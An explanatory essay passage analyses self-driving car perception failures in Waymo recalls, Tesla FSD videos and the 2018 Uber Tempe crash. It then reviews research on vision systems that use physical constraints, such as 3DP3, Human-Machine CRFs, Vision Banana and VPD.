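Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives the filing's account of a crash on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. When the intersection seemed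 clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The system must have labelled the officer's signal correctly at first, because the car obeyed it. According to TecnoAndroid, the car did not retain the signal, which would be a tracking failure. This fits the facts, but the software might instead have retained the signal and wrongly treated a clear intersection as permission to go, which would be an error in its rule for how long a signal lasts.

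A tracking failure of this kind could occur when a truck 16 m long, crossing at 10 km/h, blocks a car's narrow line of sight to an officer who has ordered it to stop. The truck would block the view for about 6 seconds, so software that discarded any person it hadn't detected for 3 seconds would lose track of the officer. A human driver knows that the officer is still behind the truck and that the order to stop holds until the officer changes it.

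In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records one injury. According to Waymo, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. If this is right, the system may have interpreted everything visible correctly. Even a perfect depth map and segmentation would not show a hidden child, but many drivers near a school slow down beside parked vehicles in case a child is behind one.

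### School buses, closed lanes and other signals to stop

Flashing red lights on a stopped school bus mean that children may be crossing in front of it, out of sight. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had approached such a bus from a side street and passed in front of it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes an incident on 22 September 2025 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm.

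Slowing down for the bus suggests that the system had detected it. The system may have misread the stop arm or had a poor rule for when to continue. Waymo completed a software fix in November 2025, and a year later NHTSA began checking whether it had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that most of the incidents occurred after the fix.

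At road works, a system has to interpret a combination of ordinary objects. A row of cones across a lane means that the lane is closed, but a system could outline and label every cone correctly and still miss this. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons why its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones: they might fail to recognise the zone, or they might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a failure of interpretation and the second is a failure of planning. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars drove past ramp-closure signs.

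That recall followed at least 13 incidents. The second recall of November 2026 also covers closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight such incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide.

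A driving system can detect a hazard correctly and still respond unsafely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads, where a car might slow down after detecting water that could be too deep to cross, but still drive into it.

Public evidence about errors by Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which drives under a person's supervision, often doesn't show which step failed. In August 2026, a driver posted a video from a railway crossing with flashing lights. Phonandroid's *Deux ans plus tard, le FSD de Tesla n'a toujours pas réglé* (2026) reports that the car slowed to about 15 km/h, then started to cross before the driver braked. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) adds that, according to the driver, the car nearly drove into the train. The system might have missed the train, misread the lights or applied the wrong rule.

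### A pickup truck at the wrong angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards along a turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused injuries.

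Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, attributes the collisions to incorrect prediction of the pickup's movement. It doesn't explain what the software predicted or why. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that the problem arose because the two trucks kept pointing in different directions.

Vehicles normally travel roughly in line with their bodies, so a system that relies on this pattern could mispredict the path of a vehicle towed at an angle. Suppose the pickup sits at 20° to the road while the tow truck pulls it straight ahead at 10 m/s. If the software predicts that the pickup will move along the line of its own body, after 2 seconds the predicted position is 20 × sin 20° = 6.8 m to one side of the true one. That is nearly two lane widths, so the software could predict that the lane will be clear when the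 pickup is still in it.

The system may have segmented the two trucks perfectly, but to predict their movement, it also had to represent the connection between them. It may have treated them as independent, which is the opposite of the centaur error, where two bodies that should be separate are joined.

Common knowledge about towing would have helped. People who have seen a breakdown know that a tow truck often lifts one end of a vehicle, and that the towed vehicle follows the truck with nobody steering it. They can apply this even if they have never seen a vehicle towed at this exact angle. A driver who knew nothing about towing could still watch the pickup for a few seconds and notice that it wasn't leaving the lane.

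### A horse-drawn carriage on a Tesla display

In a 2022 video, a Tesla's display shows the horse-drawn carriage ahead of it as other kinds of vehicle, including a truck. AI Incident Database's *Report 2265* (2022) reproduces a tweet about the video, whose writer calls it a great example of how deep learning models struggle with images unlike their training data. The writer also wonders how many carriages the model had seen. It is reasonable to guess that it had seen few, but the video doesn't show what was in the training data.

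The label is visibly wrong. The grouping is harder to judge, because treating a horse and carriage as one object may be sensible when they move together. A driver would still want to know that one part is an animal, because horses can get frightened. A carriage may also travel at only 10 km/h on a road where trucks travel at 80 km/h.

The wrong label could also affect a camera-only car's estimate of distance. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a carriage 2 m wide spans 100 pixels at 20 m. A system that mistook the carriage for a truck 2.5 m wide and judged distance from that width would place it at 1,000 × 2.5 / 100 = 25 m, which is 5 m too far. The video does not show that this happened, and Tesla's software could also estimate distance from movement or from the point where the wheels meet the road.

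A display can draw only the shapes its designers supplied. If those shapes did not include a carriage, the truck may have been the closest match, and the software that planned the car's path may have had a more cautious description, such as a large, slow object of unknown type. The video is good evidence that the display was wrong, but much weaker evidence that the planning software was wrong too.

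### A woman pushing a bicycle

The most detailed public record concerns a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, driving itself at night with a human operator behind the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's internal data for its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The data show how the label and the predicted path kept changing:

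| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
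| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. A person pushing a bicycle is not especially rare, but the combination seems not to have fit any of the available categories. When the system labelled her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it sometimes predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, but she was walking across the lanes.

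Each change of label made this worse, because the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the previous label. A person walking at 1.3 m/s covers 3.4 m, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. A system that had kept those positions could have detected the sideways movement without classifying the object.

A correct label wouldn't have been a complete fix, because the NTSB found that the design made no provision for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. The software didn't assign them the goal of crossing the road, although it might have extrapolated their path from their speed if it had labelled them consistently. Drivers know that people cross where it is convenient, especially when the nearest crosswalk is far away. They would also expect somebody pushing a bicycle across a road to keep going.

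The sensors made the first detection early enough for the car to stop. The car was travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s), so it was about 110 m away at that point, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 28 m. Uber later ran newer software on the recorded data and reported that this version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, nearly 80 m away.

Errors in perception and prediction were only part of the cause. When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed its response by one second, as designed, to prevent unnecessary hard braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

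### What lidar can and cannot correct

Uber's test car had lidar, which measures distance directly, and *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment* lists lidar among the sensors on Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation cars. In the harbour scene, a car's lidar would detect a boat on the truck at 100 m but probably not a hull 2,000 m away, so the lack of a return from the boat would suggest that it isn't on the truck. Lidar would also measure a street painted on a wall as a flat surface.

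Accurate distances alone didn't show that the pickup in Phoenix would follow the tow truck or that Herzberg was crossing. Measurements over several seconds could have shown some of this, but only if the software connected them correctly.

Lidar can also miss thin objects. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating how well the cars detected and responded to such objects. It cited 7 collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo reported 9 more, all without injuries. The filing attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the object, but doesn't specify which step failed in each case.

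A chain would be hard for lidar to detect. If a lidar's horizontal rows of beams are 0.1° apart, the gap between rows is about 5 cm at 30 m. A level chain 1 cm thick could fall between two rows, although a sagging one would probably cross some of them. People can use the posts at either end as a clue, because they know that owners hang chains between posts to close driveways.

Tesla relies on cameras and stopped using radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine incidents, including a pedestrian's death, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This failure occurs earlier than mislabeling, since the system has to detect an object before it can label it. Jalopnik argues that radar or lidar would have helped, though the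 argument is stronger for radar because fog and dust scatter lidar's laser light.

A lidar may measure the distance to a cloud of smoke that a car could drive through. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). A distance measurement alone doesn't distinguish smoke from a solid obstacle, so the system has to use other evidence, such as how the cloud moves and changes shape.

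### Incidents without error rates

Companies rarely publish the depth maps, labels and predictions that would show exactly what went wrong. Waymo's filings on the pickup and on the chains both list the cause as "not reported". Tesla withheld the written accounts of four crashes involving its Cybercab test vehicles in September 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The Uber crash is unusually clear because investigators obtained the internal data.

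Incident counts also don't give an error rate unless we know how many trips could have produced the same error. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, 2026). At that rate, the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November would include about 2.9 million trips, and the 11 closed-lane incidents would be about 1 in 260,000 trips. But most trips never come near a closed freeway lane. If only 1 in 1,000 did, there would be about 2,900 encounters, and the error rate would be about 1 in 260 encounters.

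The pickup is a more extreme example. Waymo's cars had driven over 10 million miles by February 2024, so two collisions with a towed vehicle at an odd angle is fewer than one per 5 million miles. Yet both Waymo cars in the company's account of that day hit the pickup. Any other Waymo car that passed it safely would probably not appear in the filing, so the failure rate in that situation could be anywhere up to 100%. The second collision also adds less evidence than an independent one would, because the two cars ran similar software and were likely to make the same mistake.

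## Systems given physical knowledge and systems given more data

Waymo could try to prevent crashes like the one with the towed pickup in Phoenix by writing in a rule that a towed vehicle follows the one pulling it, or by training its software on many more examples of towing. Researchers have tried both approaches on still images. Building in physical knowledge has usually brought modest gains, often with the help of information that a photograph doesn't provide, such as measured depth or a list of the objects present. Systems trained on far more images have scored high on standard tests, but high scores on ordinary photographs are weak evidence that a system will interpret unusual ones correctly.

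### One camera for every object

Hoiem, Efros and Hebert, in *Putting Objects in Perspective*, use the rule that links an object's height to the horizon and the camera's height to make all the objects in a photograph consistent with each other, since one camera took the whole picture. Rearranged to predict an object's size in the image, the rule is

expected image height = real height × pixels from base to horizon / camera height

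A 2008 system models the real height of each object category as a bell curve. Adults average 1.70 m with a standard deviation of 8.5 cm, and cars average 1.59 m with a standard deviation of 21 cm. If the camera is 1.67 m high and a person's feet are 100 pixels below the horizon, the person should be about 102 pixels tall, give or take 5. A "person" 40 pixels tall in that position is probably a false detection.

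The system starts with dozens of candidate cars and people from an ordinary detector, along with a rough division of the image into ground, sky and vertical surfaces. Confident detections narrow down the horizon's position and the camera's height, and these estimates then change the probability of every other candidate.

Hoiem and colleagues tested this on 422 street photographs containing 923 cars and 720 pedestrians. When they allowed five false detections per image, the full system missed 22% fewer cars and 23% fewer pedestrians than the detector alone. With a better detector and one false detection allowed per image, the share of pedestrians found rose from 57% to 66%, and the share of cars found rose from 45% to 50%.

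Another version of the system used general knowledge about camera heights for each object separately, without requiring all the objects to share one camera. It found 5 percentage points fewer cars and 8 points fewer pedestrians than the full system. These differences are nearly as large as the full system's whole improvement over the better detector, so most of the benefit seems to have come from this shared-camera requirement.

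The rule assumes that everything stands on the same flat ground. In one photograph, the system missed a person who looked too tall because they were standing on a step. Suppose an average adult stands on a 30 cm step, 10 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The rule gives a height of 2.07 m, which is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and about 15,000 times less probable than an average height. Hoiem and colleagues suggest giving objects some probability of being off the ground, which would make the rule less strict. The system also sometimes reported pedestrians in plausible places where there were none.

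If developers extended this system to ships and boats, it would reject the boat on the truck because the visible hull begins above the horizon, but it would reject the real ship for the same reason.

### Balance and support

Gupta, Efros and Hebert's *Blocks World Revisited* (2010) represents an outdoor photograph as a set of solid blocks with rough masses. Their program starts with empty ground and adds blocks one at a time, checking each arrangement against the image and against simple rules of geometry and balance. A set of blocks that would topple therefore counts as a poor explanation of the picture. The method divided photographs into surfaces more accurately than an earlier method that represented surfaces but not solid objects.

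Checking for balance is a weak test in the ship example, because the program, like a mental simulation, would accept the hull on the truck if a depth error had already reduced its estimated size to 10 m.

*Indoor Segmentation and Support Inference from RGBD Images* (Silberman, Hoiem and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that infers what holds up each object in a room. It uses colour images with measured depth, which became the NYU Depth V2 dataset. The system assigns each region a support, which can be the floor, another visible region or something hidden from view. It also infers whether the support comes from below, as with a cup on a table, or from behind, as with a picture on a wall. It makes these decisions together because a decision about one object affects others. The researchers found that information about support also improved segmentation.

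The correct interpretation is that the ship has a hidden support, the water behind the truck. But the truck's deck touches the hull in the image, so a system would need evidence to infer that the water supports the ship, rather than the truck. Measured depth could provide that evidence in a room, but an ordinary depth camera can't measure the distance to a ship 2 km away.

### Searching for a scene that explains the image

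A robot's vision system may report that a plate is floating above a table, or that a fork leaning against a bowl passes through it. MIT EECS's *Machines that see the world more like humans do* gives these as examples of the errors that led to the development of 3DP3, a system built at MIT.

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) treats vision almost literally as computer graphics in reverse. Its program proposes a 3D scene, calculates the depth image the scene would produce, and compares it with the measured one. It then changes the scene and repeats the comparison. The program needs a depth image from a sensor, and in the experiments it was also given the number and types of objects. It learns the 3D shape of each type beforehand, from as few as five depth images of the object alone.

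Each proposed scene includes a tree of contacts, in which an object either has an independent position or lies against a face of another object. With two objects, there are three possible trees: both are independent, the first rests on the second, or the second rests on the first. Under the prior, every tree is equally probable, and an independent object can be anywhere in the scene, at any angle. An object in contact must lie nearly flat against the other, with a typical gap of about 1 cm.

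The published settings imply a strong preference for contact. For a box lying flat on another in a scene 1 m across, the contact rule multiplies the probability of the box's position by about 40 for its height and 500 for its tilt. The program must also select which of the six faces on each box is touching the other box, which divides the result by 36. The box is therefore about 550 times (40 × 500 / 36) as probable in that position as it would be if the program treated it as independent of the other box.

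The program can still infer that a box is floating, because it can always treat the box as independent. In one published example, it infers that one clamp lies flat on a box and that a second doesn't lie flat on anything. Clear depth readings can therefore outweigh the preference for contact, which makes this preference much safer than an absolute rule.

The search makes small random changes to the positions and the tree. It usually keeps changes that explain the image better, and occasionally keeps worse ones to avoid getting stuck. In tests on 2,949 real images of household objects, it started from positions estimated by DenseFusion, a neural network. 3DP3 placed a bowl to within 0.5 cm in 93% of images, compared with 87% for a version without the contact prior and 50% for DenseFusion. But for one type of can, the contact prior lowered accuracy from 79% to 74%, while DenseFusion reached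 84%.

In a harder test on 2,000 rendered images, the search started without DenseFusion. The table combines the published results for five types of object, weighted by how often each type appeared.

| Scene | 3DP3 | 3DP3 without contact | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object on a table | 84% | 77% | 28% |
| A stack of two objects | 66% | 55% | 23% |
| An object partly outside the picture | 51% | 51% | 4% |
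| One object partly hiding another | 37% | 30% | 38% |

*Share of objects placed to within 0.5 cm*

For stacked objects, most of the gain over DenseFusion remains when the contact prior is removed, so it must come from the search and the shape models. The contact prior adds another 11 percentage points. With a tolerance of 2 cm instead of 0.5 cm, the three scores for stacks are 94%, 93% and 87%, so the prior mostly improved positions that were already close to correct.

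The scenes in the last row are the most similar to the centaur and the ship. DenseFusion did as well as the full 3DP3 system on them, largely because they all contain the same cracker box, which DenseFusion placed more accurately. On the other objects, 3DP3 scored 38% and DenseFusion 17%.

These tables score positions, so they don't show how many floating or interpenetrating objects 3DP3 corrected. The program also has no rule about stability and allows two objects to occupy the same space, such as a fork passing through a bowl, though the contact prior may discourage this.

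Gothoskar and colleagues also adapted the method to objects that are completely hidden. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be present or absent, and a fifth of its possible positions are hidden behind other objects. If the mug isn't visible, the probability that it is present falls from 50% to 17%, and if it is present, it must be in one of the hidden positions. Similar reasoning would help a self-driving car keep track of a police officer hidden behind a passing truck.

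All this makes 3DP3 about 20 times slower than DenseFusion. The prior can also be wrong. Gothoskar and colleagues warn that a badly chosen contact prior could make a system less reliable when the scene contains a person in a wheelchair. For example, a rule that people stand with their feet on the floor would fit that person badly.

### The ship and the truck in an explicit model

Applying 3DP3 to the harbour photograph is hypothetical, because the program's settings suit objects on a table. The ship would also be beyond a depth camera's range, so the program would have to compare the rendered scene with the photograph's colours. Gothoskar and colleagues demonstrated a version that does this, but only on simple rendered scenes.

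Suppose the program has models of a truck 10 m long and a container ship 200 m long. If it puts the ship on the truck, 100 m from the camera, the rendered ship spans 2,000 pixels, but the ship in the photograph spans 100. The two sizes match only if the ship is about 2,000 m away. The search therefore rejects the impossible scene because the model of the ship has a fixed size, and it needs no rule about weight.

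The program's answer depends heavily on its list of objects. If the list contains a 10 m boat instead of a ship, the program will put the boat on the truck, and the contact prior will strengthen this interpretation. A program that could choose between the two would have the same 10 to 1 odds in favour of the boat as any other system, unless it used further evidence. The rows of windows would help, but 3DP3 builds its shapes from small cubes, and such a coarse model might leave out the windows.

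Developers could also add a rule about loads. A rule that vehicles cannot carry ships would reject real photographs of ships on shipyard trailers. A weight limit for each type of vehicle would be more accurate, but someone would have to supply those limits and a weight for every object.

### Human answers inside a machine's model

Developers of a vision system with several components need to know which one to improve. Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues investigated this in *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Scene Understanding* by replacing parts of a system with people. The system is a conditional random field, a model that scores combinations of labels and gives higher scores to those that fit together. Its components label small segments of an image and the larger regions around them, accept or reject detected objects, and decide which categories and type of scene are present,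 but none handles depth or weight.

More than 500 people took part online. For one component, they labelled small segments without seeing the rest of the photograph, and they were right 72.2% of the time. The machine's classifier, which could also use the surroundings of each segment, was right 77.4% of the time. Yet replacing the machine's labels with the human ones raised the accuracy of the whole system from 77.2% to 82.3%.

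This seems to be because people and the machine made different mistakes. The machine tended to confuse things that appear next to each other, such as birds and grass, while people confused things that look alike, such as cars and boats. The machine also tended to repeat the same mistake across a whole region. The rest of the system can correct one wrong segment if its neighbours are right, but that is much harder when the segments are all wrong in the same way.

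The team tested this explanation by giving the machine's classifier a smaller window around each pixel, 30 by 30 pixels instead of 200 by 200. The classifier's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 75.6%, but the accuracy of the whole system rose to 79.6%.

Checking a depth map against a segmentation will not reveal a faint edge between the hull and the deck if both models miss it, because their outputs will agree. A less accurate segmenter that relied on other evidence, such as the shape of the hull, might be more useful for this check.

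Statistics about which objects appear together had almost no effect, even when people supplied them. Perfect object detections raised the detection score from 46.8 to 93.9. Perfect or human answers for several other components, but not for the detector, raised it only to 54.3, so the detector was the main limit on that task.

When given context, people made better use of it than the machine did. In another test, Mottaghi and colleagues gave both people and the machine the correct categories, boxes around the objects and other information about each photograph. People's accuracy on individual segments rose from 30.7% to 86.7%, while the machine's rose from 72.7% to 84.4%. On boat segments, people's accuracy rose from 6% to 100% and the machine's from 0% to 75%. The system dates from 2012 and recognises only 21 categories, so a current one may be limited by quite different things.

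### Image generators as depth estimators

Vision Banana, an image generator retrained for depth and segmentation, is an example of the other remedy, giving a system more data. Its developers gave it no rules about support or weight, and all the depth examples they added came from rendered scenes. Gabeur and colleagues argue that its original training to generate images gives the model broad knowledge of the sizes and distances of objects.

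The table compares it with two specialist depth models by the percentage of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Test set | Vision Banana | UniK3D | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Depth V2 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| iBims-1 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 83.0 |
| ETH3D | 93.5 | 68.7 | 90.8 |
| DIODE, indoor scenes | 91.7 | 71.3 | 66.4 |
| KITTI | 91.5 | 81.2 | 62.9 |
| nuScenes | 64.3 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
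| Average | 88.2 | 82.3 | 80.2 |

Vision Banana had the best average, but it did far worse than both specialists on nuScenes, a driving dataset. KITTI also consists of driving scenes, so the setting alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show the effect of more data on its own, because the models also differ in structure and training objectives.

In segmentation, Vision Banana scored slightly higher than SAM 3 on two tests that describe the target in a longer phrase or require some reasoning to identify it (73.8 against 73.4, and 79.3 against 77.0). Gabeur and colleagues paired SAM 3 with a language model on both tests, but used one with Vision Banana only on the second.

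Most prompts in SAM 3's instance segmentation test name something that isn't in the image. Gabeur and colleagues didn't train Vision Banana to return an empty mask in such cases, so they use a separate language model to check first whether the object is present. If that model reported that a centaur was present in the pony photograph, Vision Banana might well draw a mask for one.

Gabeur and colleagues suggest that generative training also avoids the in-between distances that squared error can produce, because a generative model produces one of the possible answers. Specialist models have their own solutions; the Segment Anything models, for example, propose several masks during training, and the loss applies to only one of them.

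A model that settles on one answer avoids the compromise, but its answer can still be wrong. With odds of 10 to 1 for the boat, even a model that sampled answers in proportion to their probability would choose the distant ship only about once in 11 attempts. Gabeur and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, and good benchmark scores don't test it directly. A direct test would use images with two known interpretations and measure how often the output falls between them.

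The way Vision Banana represents depth creates a separate problem for the ship. The model paints each distance as a colour, after first converting it to a scale from 0 to 1:

position on the scale = 1 − 1 / (1 + distance / 10)²

with the distance in metres. A change from 1 m to 2 m moves the position from 0.17 to 0.31, but the truck at 100 m is already at 0.992 and the ship at 2,000 m is at 0.99998. The scale then runs along the edges of a cube of colours. If the path has seven edges with 255 steps each, only about 15 of the 1,785 steps separate the truck from the ship.

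An error of one step could move the ship from 2,000 m to about 400 m. The ship would still be behind the truck, but its estimated length would fall from 200 m to 40 m. This scale suits robots, which need accurate distances to things within reach. Gabeur and colleagues also acknowledge that the image generator takes far more computing power to run than a small specialist model.

### New combinations, new conditions and added language

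Kang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested more directly whether a model learns physical laws from examples. They trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional objects that moved and collided according to simple mechanics, then had the models continue new videos from their first frames.

The models did very well when the new videos were like the training data. When familiar elements appeared in new combinations, they improved as the training data became more varied. But they failed when values such as speed lay outside the training range, even when they were larger and trained on more data. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating similar training cases instead of learning general laws. Colour had the most influence on which cases they imitated, followed by size, speed and shape.

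The harbour photograph is mainly a new combination of familiar objects, so these results give some reason to expect more varied data to help. But a model that relied heavily on colour might match the grey hull above a grey truck to ordinary grey loads. The models tested learned only from very simple simulated videos, so the results don't show how a generator trained on huge numbers of real images would behave.

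Language is another way to give a depth model more information. Chatterjee, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Language Guidance for Low-Level Vision Tasks*, studied VPD, a depth model built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. VPD receives a photograph and a sentence about the type of scene, such as "a photo of a kitchen". The researchers used the true depths and object outlines in NYU Depth V2 to write more specific sentences that should help the model, such as "a cabinet is farther away than an apple".

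Instead, the depth maps got worse. In one experiment, the researchers trained separate versions of the model with different kinds of sentence:

| Sentences used in training and testing | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scene | 86.1% | 0.382 m |
| Spatial relations only | 84.4% | 0.424 m |
| Type of scene and spatial relations | 81.9% | 0.440 m |

*The typical error is the root mean square error.*

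The effect was much larger when the original VPD, trained only with scene descriptions, received the spatial sentences without further training. Its typical error rose from 0.252 m with a scene description to 1.045 m with sentences about depth alone. This comparison is less fair because the sentences were unfamiliar to the original model, whereas the new versions in the first experiment had been trained with them.

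Chatterjee and colleagues also found that language-guided models became less robust than vision-only models as test images grew less like the training data. So adding "a ship is behind a truck" to the harbour photograph might not correct the depth map, even though the sentence states the correct order. The model may use the sentence mainly as a clue to typical room layouts. VPD is an early model of this kind, and newer ones may be better at connecting words with particular objects. Yao and colleagues had more success with their fusion method, which used the language model for the narrower task of looking for glass and mirrors.

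### Physical corrections to learned reconstructions

Some recent systems combine learned models with explicit physical constraints. *CAST* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs a 3D scene from one photograph. The system segments the objects, estimates their relative depth and uses a GPT-based model to infer how they relate to each other. A generator then creates the full shape of each object, including hidden parts, and another model positions the objects in the scene. Finally, the system adjusts their positions to remove gaps and overlaps that conflict with the inferred relations.

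This addresses two weaknesses of 3DP3, since developers don't have to supply a model of each object in advance and the system penalises objects that pass through each other. But the corrections depend on the inferred relations. If the language model inferred that the truck was carrying the ship, the last step could close any remaining gap between the hull and the deck, making the interpretation more physically plausible but still wrong. With the centaur photograph, a relation such as "the person is riding the horse" could likewise make the system move the person onto the horse's back.

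The system in *HoloScene* (2025) uses video instead of a single photograph. It represents objects, their physical properties and the relations between them, and searches for a reconstruction that fits the video, physical constraints and what a generative model has learned about shapes. Video provides evidence that can't be recovered from a single frame, even with physical rules or more training. For example, if the harbour camera moved, a reconstruction that kept the hull on the deck would no longer fit the images.
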